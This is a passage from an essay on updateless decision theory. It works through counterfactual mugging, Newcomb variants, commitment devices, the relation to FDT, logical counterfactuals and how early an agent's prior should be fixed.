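2. List the possible worlds, with the probability each one has under the prior.
3. Score each policy by multiplying each world's probability by the utility the agent would get there under that policy, and adding up the results.
4. Pick the policy with the highest score.
5. Look up what that policy prescribes for the actual observation, and do it.

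As a formula, the score of a policy π is:

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

The sum runs over the possible worlds w. The agent uses its actual observation only in the last step, whereas an agent following CDT or EDT first updates on its observation and then compares acts.

The standard illustration comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor known to be honest and reliable tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

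The agent only has a choice on tails, so there are two policies to score:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

A UDT agent that learns the coin landed tails therefore pays the $100. A CDT or EDT agent updates first, so it gives heads a probability of zero, compares −$100 with $0, and refuses. Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. If its accuracy is R, paying is worth R × $5,000 − $50 and refusing is worth (1 − R) × $5,000, so paying is better whenever R is above 0.505.

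Nesov stipulates that you hear about the arrangement only after the toss and will never meet the predictor again. With advance notice, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused. Without it, only your own reasoning can make you pay. (Whether you *ought* to pay depends on whether a commitment you never made has any force, which is a separate question.)

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the agent correctly in one world, which has probability 0.99, and incorrectly in the other. The best of the four policies is still to one-box on seeing the million and two-box on seeing an empty box, which has an expected payoff of $990,010. So a UDT agent that sees the million leaves the other $1,000 behind. Schwarz considers this irrational, because taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more, but grants that almost everyone who takes one box ends up with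 a million. The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether to treat seeing the million as given when comparing the options.

UDT's answers depend on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. Suppose the agent meets this second predictor with probability p and the first with probability 1 − p. The paying policy is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and the refusing policy p × $10,000, so a UDT agent pays only if p is below about 33%. Above that, it refuses even after meeting the first predictor.

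### The agent as a program

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) first stated UDT, a few months after Nesov's post. Dai treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The universe is a larger program that calls S at various points. By choosing Y, the agent determines what every call to S with input X returns, as well as what any logically equivalent program returns, such as a predictor's simulation of the agent. For each possible output, a "mathematical intuition" module estimates how the larger program would run, and S returns the output with the highest expected utility.

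In Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100 and the sides of the coin are swapped, so the agent is asked to pay on heads. If S returns "give $100", the agent ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050. If the agent refuses, it has $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950.

Despite the name, an updateless agent still uses evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the balls that are left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same answers.

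In ordinary problems, UDT and updating agree because a policy's score splits into separate parts. Suppose the agent's payoff in each world depends only on how it responds to the observation it makes in that world. Then V(π) is a sum with one part for each observation, and the agent can choose the best act for each part separately. For a given observation, the best act has the highest total of P(w) × U(w, act) over the worlds in which the agent makes that observation. Dividing this total by the probability of the observation gives the act's expected utility after updating and doesn't change which act is best. In counterfactual mugging, the score doesn't split, because what the agent would do on tails affects its payoff on heads.

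### Two copies who have to differ

Dai's first version chose an output for the input it had received, not a whole policy. Dai had assumed that the best policy would emerge from these separate choices, but in 2010 found a case in which it didn't. In that case, a predictor copies you and labels the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same.

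Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and copy 1 gets nothing either way. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then copy 1 gets $10 whether it chooses A or B. Copy 1 is indifferent in both cases, so it might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

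Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, compares whole policies:

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are tied for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If they settle on the third row, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both are paid.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the two versions side by side. The original scores each output Y for a given input X:

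EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a possible history of the world, and M is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that E would happen if the agent returned Y on receiving X. The revised version scores a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The second formula doesn't include the input the agent has received, so the agent can do the whole calculation once, before it observes anything, and look up its answers afterwards. An agent using the first formula could still succeed if its mathematical intuition happened to link the two copies' outputs correctly, but whoever built in that link would in effect have chosen the policy for the agent.

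The first version can also fail without a tie. In an example from LessWrong, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if its choice differs from the one it makes in a simulation where the coin landed the other way. An agent using the first version can choose $10 if its prior is that it would have chosen $10 in the other case. UDT1.1 compares the policies "always $10" and "always $20" and chooses the second.

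### A thousand possible volunteers

Comparing whole policies doesn't break ties, and some problems have a lot of them. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) considers 1,000 identical agents who can't communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000, and the volunteers get nothing back. If the agents are deterministic and observe the same things, either all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none do and they get $0, so none should volunteer.

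Suppose each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000. Under the policy "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does", an agent that doesn't yet know its number can expect about $999,000. But 999 other policies, each with a different volunteer, have the same expected payoff. Agents that break ties in the same way will all pick the same volunteer. If each instead picked a volunteer independently and at random, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody picked their own number, in which case they would all get nothing.

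One commenter doubts that a good decision theory must be able to pick one of several equal options without tossing a coin. Randomizing would work fairly well here. If each agent volunteered with a probability of about 0.7%, the average payoff would be about $992,000, less than the numbered agents get but far more than nothing.

The designated volunteer pays $1 and gets nothing, like the agent who pays $100 in counterfactual mugging. Committing to this way of choosing looks good only to an agent that doesn't yet know its number. As loops points out, an agent that already knows its number may not want to commit, since the tie-break might go against it.

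### Why a UDT agent never pays to be bound

A CDT agent facing a 99% accurate predictor would pay up to $979,000 on Monday to bind itself to one-boxing. A UDT agent would pay nothing, and a short proof shows that, under certain assumptions, this is true in every decision problem.

Let Π be the set of policies open to the agent. Left unbound, a UDT agent carries out the best of them, so its expected utility is the maximum of V(π) over Π. A binding device takes away some of the agent's options and leaves a smaller set, Π′. If the device costs c, then:

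(maximum of V over Π′) − c ≤ (maximum of V over Π) − c ≤ maximum of V over Π

The first step holds because the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set. The second holds because c isn't negative. Buying the device therefore never helps, and it is a loss if c is above zero. The same goes for a contract with a penalty clause, which leaves the agent's options in place but lowers the value of some policies and raises none.

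The proof doesn't apply to a CDT agent, because an unbound CDT agent gets the value of the policy it will carry out, not the maximum over Π. In Newcomb's problem that value is $11,000, and a device that prevents two-boxing raises it to $990,000. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. Their CDT agent signs if the prediction hasn't been made yet, and with a 99% accurate predictor it averages $690,000. A UDT agent declines the contract, one-boxes anyway, and averages $990,000.

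The agents also differ in counterfactual mugging. LessWrong works out when CDT and EDT agents would agree to commit themselves to paying. With Nesov's numbers, these are the most that each agent would pay for a binding device:

| When the device is on offer | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines the agent | $4,950 | $4,950 | $0 |
| After that, but before the agent learns how the coin landed | $0 | $4,950 | $0 |
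| After the agent learns that it landed tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The EDT column assumes the agent regards its own choice as good evidence of the predictor's forecast. The UDT agent never buys the device but always pays the $100 on tails.

The proof assumes, among other things, that payoffs depend only on the policy the agent follows, and not on why the agent follows it. This assumption fails if, for example, a sponsor gives $5,000 to everyone who holds a signed contract. A UDT agent will then buy a contract for $1,000.

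Another assumption is that the predictor predicts an unbound agent's choice as accurately as a bound agent's. It failed with the driver in the desert, who was right only 70% of the time, so even an agent certain to pay had reason to buy a contract the driver could read. This is probably the assumption that fails most often in practice, because other people can usually read a contract more easily than a mind.

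The agent also has to find the best policy and follow it consistently. A UDT agent that sometimes acts on impulse could benefit from a commitment device, just as people benefit from alarm clocks. A best policy must also exist. When Satan offers Eve the apple, she has no best stopping point, so she can't follow the instruction to pick the highest-scoring policy.

### Two separate changes

UDT differs from CDT in two ways that are easy to confuse. It uses the prior instead of updating on the agent's observations, and it treats the predictor's forecast as varying with the policy under consideration, even if the predictor has already made the forecast.

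Mechanised causal graphs, which MacDermott and colleagues use to classify decision theories, help to distinguish an agent's policy from its act. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each causal influence. A mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism that sets each variable, and the mechanism behind an act is the agent's policy. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the policy to the act and another from the policy to the forecast. The forecast determines what is in the large box, and the agent sees the contents before it acts.

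CDT evaluates an act by setting the act node and leaving everything upstream alone, so the forecast stays as it was. Setting the policy node instead changes the act and the forecast together. Whether to update on what the agent sees in the box is a further choice. The four combinations give these results, assuming that the predictor has already examined the agent:

| | Update on the observation | Keep the prior |
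|---|---|---|
| Forecast stays fixed | Two-box in both versions of Newcomb's problem; refuse to pay $100 | Two-box in both versions; refuse to pay $100 |
| Forecast varies with the policy | One-box if the large box is opaque, two-box if it is transparent; refuse to pay $100 | One-box in the opaque version and on seeing the million in the transparent one; pay $100 |

Keeping the prior makes no difference if the forecast stays fixed, because the dominance argument still applies. Letting the forecast vary is enough for the agent to one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where it observes nothing relevant before it chooses. The transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging require both changes, because an agent that has updated on a full box or a tails result gives no weight to the world in which a different forecast would have mattered.

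The forecast can also vary with the policy in more than one way. An agent can ask what would happen if it set the policy node, or it can treat its policy as evidence about everything correlated with it. FDT takes the first approach. According to LessWrong, Dai prefers something close to the second, in which the agent conditions on its output while still uncertain what its program will return. Both approaches lead to one-boxing, but they can differ if a policy is correlated with something that doesn't model the agent. If people with the cancer-causing lesion tend to have a policy of smoking, an agent that treats its policy as evidence may avoid smoking, while one that sets the policy node will smoke.

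### Choosing a policy too late

Everitt and colleagues show that EDT can't get UDT's results just by considering whole policies instead of single acts. They extend EDT to sequences of choices in two ways. In the first, the agent predicts what it will observe next from its history and its next act. In the second, it also conditions on everything its policy would have it do later.

The two versions can recommend different acts. In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also has unpleasant side effects. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and it may later come across a kitten. The first kind of agent draws no conclusion from an encounter that hasn't happened yet, so it goes to the doctor. The second kind notes at the start that it wouldn't pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and doesn't go.

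But when the agent can look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, both versions recommend taking both boxes after looking. Considering the whole policy doesn't help, because the agent evaluates the rest of the policy conditional on everything it has already seen. Everitt and colleagues also require a policy to be the best one when the agent recalculates after any possible history. That rules out the policy UDT picks for the transparent boxes, since an agent that recalculates after seeing the million does better by taking the extra $1,000. UDT calculates the best policy once, from the prior, and doesn't require it to still be the best when recalculated later.

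CDT has only one sequential extension in their framework. They prove that CDT's predictions of the agent's next observation are the same whether the agent intervenes on its next act or on its whole policy. An intervention on a later act can't affect an earlier observation, and interventions aren't evidence about the hidden facts. A CDT agent that plans its whole future therefore behaves exactly like one that plans one act at a time and foresees what it will do afterwards.

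### Theories close to UDT

Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do whatever it would initially have wanted to bind itself to do. Like UDT, it ranks complete strategies from an early standpoint and applies the best one without requiring any actual binding. The two theories differ mainly in how they rank strategies. Meacham's definition leaves open whether the ranking is causal or evidential. If it is causal, the theory recommends what a CDT agent would do if it had bound itself completely at the first moment of its life, which is to one-box against a predictor that examined it last Tuesday and two-box against one that read its DNA before it was born. If the ranking is evidential, the theory recommends one-boxing against both, as UDT does.

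FDT is closer still. The formal statement that Yudkowsky and Soares give is easiest to read beside the corresponding ones for EDT and CDT:

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)
- CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))
- FDT: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is utility, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" marks an intervention, which sets a variable without treating its value as evidence about its causes. P is the agent's probability distribution. G is a graph that describes how changing a computation's output would affect everything else, including a predictor's forecast.

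In the first two formulas, the agent updates on the observation x. In the third, x is only an input to the decision procedure, so FDT keeps the prior too. The formula still chooses one act for one input, as Dai's first version did. loops notes that Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, and that the difference may matter for the numbered volunteers. The version that chooses acts would probably treat agents with different numbers as independent, so nobody would volunteer. The version that chooses policies is UDT1.1 with policies scored by intervention.

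One could also try to stay within CDT and score policies by their causal effects. The answer then depends on when the policy begins to exist. If it begins to exist when the agent deliberates on Wednesday, it can't have caused Tuesday's forecast, and the agent two-boxes. If the policy is a standing feature of the agent that the predictor examined on Tuesday, it did cause the forecast, and a one-boxing policy has better effects.

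A causal decision theorist can reject the second answer, though it is attractive because the predictor must have examined something. On Tuesday the agent was in a state that was going to lead to a certain policy, and the theorist can deny that Wednesday's deliberation affected that state. The same difficulty explains why an agent of this kind still pays in Retro Blackmail, where the forecast comes from an earlier version of its code. Policy-based CDT one-boxes only if choosing a policy now counts as settling what the agent was like earlier, and CDT and UDT disagree about whether it does.

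### Policies the program will not choose

To find the best policy, a UDT agent has to score policies it won't follow. This is a problem if the agent is a deterministic program. Suppose the program will pay in counterfactual mugging. The statement that it refuses is then mathematically false, like the statement that 7 is even, and it isn't obvious what would follow if it were true. A claim about what would follow if a computation had a different result is called a logical counterfactual.

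Ordinary logic doesn't help, because a conditional with a false "if" clause is automatically true. For example, a program might have to choose between $5 and $10 by proving theorems about itself. If it can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing". It then takes the $5, and nothing it observes afterwards will contradict the theorem.

*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) makes a comic version of the same point. A delivery robot that guarantees the shortest route takes an hour, and a customer who has found a 15-minute route sues it. The robot testifies that the customer's route would have taken it six hours. The robot never took that route, so there is no observed delivery to compare with its claim.

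Supporters of FDT have long admitted that it lacks a full theory of logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein named policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two ideas that pointed towards a better theory. Yudkowsky and Soares called working out logical dependencies perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and of how similar two algorithms are, but adds that the classic decision problems don't require one.

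In October 2026, *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argued that the gap can't be filled. Yudkowsky and Soares had described the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. jessicata replies that the problem is both difficult and philosophical, and claims that the counterfactuals FDT needs do not exist, because the question of what they are is not well posed. If so, FDT's formula has no definite meaning, since nothing determines what belongs in the graph G.

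jessicata aims this argument at the published formula for FDT and explicitly not at UDT. But McAllister's formulas for UDT contain the same kind of expression. M(f, E) is the probability that history E would happen if the agent were to implement f, and a deterministic agent implements only one f. UDT leaves the interpretation of this "if" to the agent's mathematical intuition, so whether it escapes the objection depends on what that module does.

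One proposal is to use conditional probabilities. An agent that hasn't finished deliberating doesn't know what its program will return, so it can assign a probability to each output and ask what else is likely given that output. This avoids asking what an impossible world would be like. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues for this version because it secures cooperation between two realistic agents, whose algorithms are similar but not identical, while the version based on counterfactuals does not. But the proposal needs a good theory of probability for mathematical statements, and LessWrong's entry says that nobody has properly formalised one. It also makes UDT more like EDT, including in cases like the smoking lesion.

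The word "if" can also be used in two ways, which *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates with a pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is clearly true, while "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. Conditional probabilities correspond to the first use, but making a choice seems to require the second. In another approach the page discusses, an agent considering a different policy imagines that its source code was different. This is at least logically coherent, since a different program would return something different. But a similar problem arises one step earlier, because the agent then has to imagine why its programmers wrote different code.

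A more modest approach is to look only for connections that the agent can exploit. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* observes that an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its copy needs to know only that they will both cooperate or both defect. It doesn't need a complete theory of how their thoughts correspond.

The descriptions of the problems worked through here supply that kind of knowledge. They specify that the predictor is 99% accurate whatever the agent's policy is, so anyone can fill in the table of scores without deciding what would be true if a program returned something it doesn't return. The objection is much more serious for an agent that must work out for itself how its choice is connected to the rest of the world, for instance when it meets a program that only partly resembles it.

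The objection also does little to weaken UDT as a standard for judging agents from outside. *Third-person counterfactuals* distinguishes asking whether the same agent could have acted differently from asking whether another agent would have done better. An engineer choosing between a program that pays in counterfactual mugging and one that refuses is asking the second question, and can answer it by comparing two programs that could both exist. The proof that binding is worthless can also be read in these two ways. For the engineer, V(π) is what a program with policy π would earn, and the proof holds. A UDT agent can use the proof to turn down a binding contract only if it can score policies it will never follow.

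## Whether a commitment never made has any force

A UDT agent hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging because its prior makes the paying policy worth $4,950. Someone who doesn't already accept UDT can ask why a prior that gives heads a probability of one half should matter once the coin has landed tails. The usual answer appeals to precommitment:

1. Before the toss, you would have committed yourself to paying if you had been able to.
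2. You should do whatever you would have committed yourself to doing, even if you never made the commitment.
3. So you should pay.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Even CDT and EDT agents accept it if they can commit before the predictor examines them. The argument therefore depends on premise 2.

### A contract nobody signed

Premise 2 is false for most contracts. Suppose that last January you would have bought a year's fire insurance for $100 if anyone had offered it. Nobody did, and your house didn't burn down. If an insurer asks you for the premium in December, you don't owe it.

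The predictor has a better case than the insurer, because you didn't have to sign anything to be covered. It would have paid $10,000 on heads to anyone who would pay $100 on tails. But if you refuse to pay, you were never covered, so you had no benefit to pay for. If you pay, you were covered for heads, but the coin landed tails.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as if it had committed to one-boxing usually gets a million dollars, because the predictor usually treated it as committed. The opposite is true in counterfactual mugging after the coin lands tails, where an agent that acts as if it had never committed to paying is $100 better off than one that pays.

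In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality to reject premise 2. On this view, you before the toss and you after it are two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence, and neither has authority over the other. The earlier self may bind the later one if it can. An intention alone doesn't bind the later self, and it obliges that self no more than one person's support for a social norm obliges everyone else. If the two selves together do worse than they might have, that results from two decisions, and neither self controlled both.

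A defender of paying might reply that you are choosing a policy, and that "pay when asked" is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that this is true only if you evaluate policies using the prior, which doesn't take into account how the coin landed. The defender's reply therefore assumes the updateless view it was meant to support.

DiGiovanni takes the same view of Parfit's hitchhiker. *Can you control the past?* asks why someone who would gladly rig up a bomb to punish themselves for not paying the driver shouldn't just pay without it. DiGiovanni compares this to a case where your mother finds you safe in the city and the frail, harmless driver demands that she burn $5. She values your survival as much as you do, but burning the money won't make you safer. The comparison omits that the driver rescued you because of a forecast about you, not about your mother, and that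 difference matters to an FDT agent. In counterfactual mugging, though, even an accurate forecast that you would pay has brought you nothing.

### Who gets the money

Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of updateless reasoning. In "all-upside" cases, the agent does better in the situation it is in. In "mixed-upside" cases, the gain goes to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes are real.

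Agent Simulates Predictor is a case in which committing has only an upside. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the forecast before choosing. If the agent does this and then treats the forecast as fixed, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent gets $1,000. If the agent instead settles on one-boxing whatever forecast it calculates, the predictor foresees that too, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The agent can see this advantage without caring about any other possible self.

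Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, which is easier to see when the game is repeated. Suppose the predictor comes back every week for 100 weeks. If it tosses a new coin each time, an agent that always pays can expect to gain about $495,000 and will almost certainly end up rich. If it instead tosses one coin at the start and uses that result every week, always paying has the same expected value before the toss. On heads, the agent gains $1,000,000 in total, but on tails it pays $100 a week, loses $10,000 in total, and never receives anything.

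In one variant, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents that always pay make $9,900 whatever happens, while agents that always refuse get nothing. An agent that ignores everything about the other side of the coin can therefore end up with less money, which refutes the principle that only outcomes consistent with what you know can matter. But the variant doesn't show that you should pay in the original case, because in the variant the agent that pays also gets the $9,900. If your choices on heads and tails are linked, you can pay for entirely selfish reasons.

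The hitchhiker falls somewhere between the two kinds. By the time it reaches town, paying can only cost it $1,000. But the agent at the cash machine has itself benefited from being disposed to pay, since it would probably have died in the desert otherwise. Someone could reasonably pay the driver and still refuse the mugger.

### What a payer has to assume

Defenders of paying have offered several reasons to accept premise 2, or to manage without it.

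One argument for paying in a counterfactual mugging, even if you never committed to it, is that you would endorse paying if you reflected on how to make decisions. If you choose a decision rule now for future cases, the best rule by your current estimates is one that pays. You would also keep to that rule when someone asked you for $100, because you would be using it to judge whether to pay. This is a good argument for adopting such a rule before you know how the coin landed. But an agent that first reflects after seeing tails has different estimates, and by those estimates the best rule is to pay in all future muggings but refuse this one.

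The result also depends on which question the agent asks. Suppose an EDT agent asks which rule will have the highest expected utility in each future situation, given what it will know by then. The answer is EDT, but the reasoning is circular because EDT already uses that standard. If the agent instead asks which rule has the highest expected utility given what it knows today, the answer is close to UDT. This gives special weight to today's beliefs, and an agent that has already seen the coin can likewise give special weight to its current beliefs.

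Some defenders add that refusing to pay is inconsistent. In the discussion of Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a reader objects that a sophisticated chooser, which plans by working backwards, never intended to pay, so it isn't abandoning a plan when it refuses. Another commenter replies that before hearing the result, such a chooser would still rewrite itself as a payer if it could. Under Soto's notion of stability, an agent shouldn't need commitments at all. The first reader says this begs the question, which seems right if the aim is to persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with needing commitments.

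Another defence is that you may care about what would have happened on heads. This gives you an ordinary reason to pay if you care enough. Suppose a dollar in the unrealised outcome is worth k times as much to you as a real one. With a fair coin, paying is worthwhile if k × $10,000 is more than $100, so k only has to exceed 0.01. If the predictor had offered $101 instead of $10,000, k would have to exceed about 0.99. UDT in effect sets k at 1, so money you know you will never receive counts as much as money you have. That is an assumption about the agent's goals, and an agent with different goals doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

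Finally, Nesov stipulated that you hadn't heard of the arrangement before the toss, so your past self never asked you for anything. This makes it hard to defend paying as cooperation with your past self, like honouring an agreement that has become inconvenient. Defenders can avoid this problem by recommending one very general commitment, made today, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Because that commitment is actually made, they no longer need premise 2. But this amounts to resolute choice with a very broad plan, and it gives no reason to pay to anyone who hasn't adopted the plan. DiGiovanni also suspects that people overestimate how binding such commitments are, since they could still decide otherwise when the time comes.

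These defences show that many agents have reason to become payers, but not that a selfish agent should hand over $100 when it has made no commitment and has just learned that the coin landed tails.

### How early is "in advance"?

Suppose we accept premise 2 anyway. We still need to know *when* you would have made the commitment, because your beliefs at that time determine what it would have been. Let h be the probability of heads according to the prior. With a perfect predictor, paying is worth

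h × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

This is positive only if h is greater than 1/101, or about 0.99%.

| Prior probability of heads | Value of the paying policy | What a UDT agent does on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | Pays |
| 2% | $102 | Pays |
| 1/101 | $0 | Is indifferent |
| 0.5% | −$49.50 | Refuses |
| 0% | −$100 | Refuses |

Two UDT agents can therefore watch the same coin land tails and disagree about whether to pay, because one started with a prior of 2% and the other with 0.5%. Seeing the result can't settle the disagreement, because neither agent uses it to score its policies. An ordinary agent that updates is like the agent in the bottom row.

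Setting the prior at 50% because the coin is fair assumes a standpoint from which you know about the coin and the predictor's offer but not the result. In Nesov's story you never occupied such a standpoint. *Can you control the past?* raises this problem, along with the question of how far back to go, perhaps to childhood or even to before birth. Few people would want to act on policies they would have chosen as children. The standpoint has to be invented by taking your present knowledge and deleting how the coin landed, which requires someone to decide what to delete.

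If an engineer builds the agent, whether a commitment it never made has any force depends partly on what the engineer knows. An engineer who has already seen the coin land tails, and who isn't updateless, has no reason to build an agent that will pay for that particular toss.

The problem gets worse with several agents. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* compares updateless agents to people who try to reach fair agreements from behind a veil of ignorance, setting aside what they know about their own position. Agents often have similar beliefs because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. If each of them sets that learning aside, they have no reason to expect their priors to match.

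*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a related choice facing parties who want an AI to serve all of them. They could agree now on how much weight to give each party's goals, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know more mathematics. They could let the AI work out the weights later, when it knows the relevant facts. Or they could bargain as if they knew even less than they do now. Each option sets a different date for "in advance", and a party has reason to favor the date under which it expects to do better.

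### What an ignorant prior costs

An agent that acts on an early prior may be acting on beliefs it has good reason to think are false. The second predictor described earlier pays $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. A UDT agent whose prior gave a 40% chance of meeting the second predictor refuses to pay the first, even after learning for certain that it has met the first. It would have paid if it had updated on which predictor it met but not on the coin.

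Realistic agents need broad priors because they don't know at first what kind of world they are in. A broad prior will include many strange possibilities like the second predictor, and a UDT agent may keep making sacrifices for them long after ruling them out.

Yudkowsky objects, in the discussion of Soto's post, to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. He says they can learn anything they like, and that learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted. This is true, and the urn example shows that a UDT agent often behaves like one that updates. Soto agrees but says the real trade-off is whether to let an act depend on a piece of information. Letting it depend allows the agent to respond well to its situation, but an agent that doesn't can sometimes do better against others who would exploit the dependence, or benefit its other possible selves.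 According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, no rule can settle this choice in every case without relying on the agent's beliefs, and these have to be beliefs it formed before it learned much.

One partial remedy is to be updateless about each observation for a while and then update on it. Such an agent pays the predictor that reuses one coin for some weeks and then stops. Stopping is a mistake according to its original prior, so at the start the agent would want to turn itself into one that never stops. But that is a strong reason only if the agent trusts its original prior, and it shouldn't trust that prior if it knows its early beliefs were full of nonsense.

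Macé, Clifton and Kollin address a narrower problem in *Open-minded updatelessness*, in which the prior leaves out a possibility that the agent hasn't thought of. Their example is a game of chicken, in which Alice and another driver head straight for each other. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first, but predicts her policy perfectly and picks the best response to it. If her policy is to drive straight whatever happens, the other driver foresees this and swerves, so that policy looks best to her.

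But there may also be crazy drivers, who never swerve. If Alice's prior gives a crazy driver probability c, driving straight on is worth −10c. A policy of swerving when the other driver doesn't is worth −1, so it is better if c is above 1/10. Suppose that crazy drivers don't occur to Alice until she sees the other car keep coming. Updateless agents can respond in two ways:

- A *closed-minded* agent sticks to the policy it chose before it thought of crazy drivers. If it has met one, it crashes.
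- An *open-minded* agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of them then, and follows the best policy by that prior. If the answer is 1/2, driving on is worth −5, so it swerves.

The open-minded agent still doesn't update. It adds crazy drivers to its prior, but it doesn't treat the fact that this driver kept going as evidence that the driver is crazy.

An open-minded agent can be exploited. A normal driver who foresees how Alice will reason can drive straight on just to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, although she would have got 0 against this driver by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid this kind of exploitation while also following the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer that the agent follow that policy, even though others will sometimes exploit it.

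In counterfactual mugging, open-mindedness changes little. The agent has already considered both heads and tails, so it has nothing to add to its prior, and it pays. Its prior also already included the second predictor, at 40%, so it has nothing to add there either. One of the idea's originators, commenting on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, says that an agent may also revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting priors. That could lower the 40%, but only if the agent finds a principle by which the figure was too high from the start, not because it has since learned that the second predictor isn't there.

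### A digit of pi

In another version of the problem, the millionth decimal digit of pi replaces the coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks you for $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives you $10,000, provided it predicts you would have paid had the digit been even.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent should sometimes pay even if it can calculate the digit. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face this problem. The AI can't calculate the digit in the time it has, but the program will be able to. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked, so the AI has one yes-or-no choice. Choosing "yes" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI gives each possibility a probability of one half, the bet is worth $4,950, and it should write a program that pays.

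The program then calculates that the digit is even. It is as certain of this as it is that 2 + 2 = 4, but it still pays the $100. It gives up the money for the sake of a world in which the digit is odd, which is mathematically impossible, whereas a coin that landed tails might have landed heads.

A commenter on the post objects that the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done after finding that it was even, but an agent that checks correctly will never find that. The post's author welcomes another reader's suggestion that the predictor should compare proofs. From the false assumption that the digit is even, one can prove both that the agent pays and that it refuses, and the predictor goes by whichever proof is shorter. Someone else asks why an agent should lose money if the digit's true value has a very short proof. The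 contradiction would then be so easy to reach that the lengths of the proofs might reveal little about the agent. The suggestion works best when the digit is hard to calculate and the agent is simple.

There is also no coin toss to separate "before" from "after". The digit is fixed throughout, and only the agent's reasoning advances. Just before the calculation finishes, the agent gives an even digit a probability of 1/2, and just afterwards a probability of 1. To apply UDT, it has to decide which stage of its reasoning supplies the prior.

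Someone who learns the millionth digit of pi can point to an earlier self who didn't know it, but many adults can't remember a time when they didn't know that the second decimal digit is 4. It would be strange to give someone $100 because that digit is even, but a UDT agent with an ignorant enough prior would do it. DiGiovanni makes the same point using a more basic fact, one's own existence. Nobody wondered, before existing, whether they would exist, or made commitments in case they did.

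### Choosing a policy early in one's reasoning

Demski, under the username abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a way for an agent with limited computing power to settle the matter. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated market of traders who bet on them. Its probabilities improve the longer it runs. The proposal has three steps:

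1. Run the inductor to an early stage, f(n).
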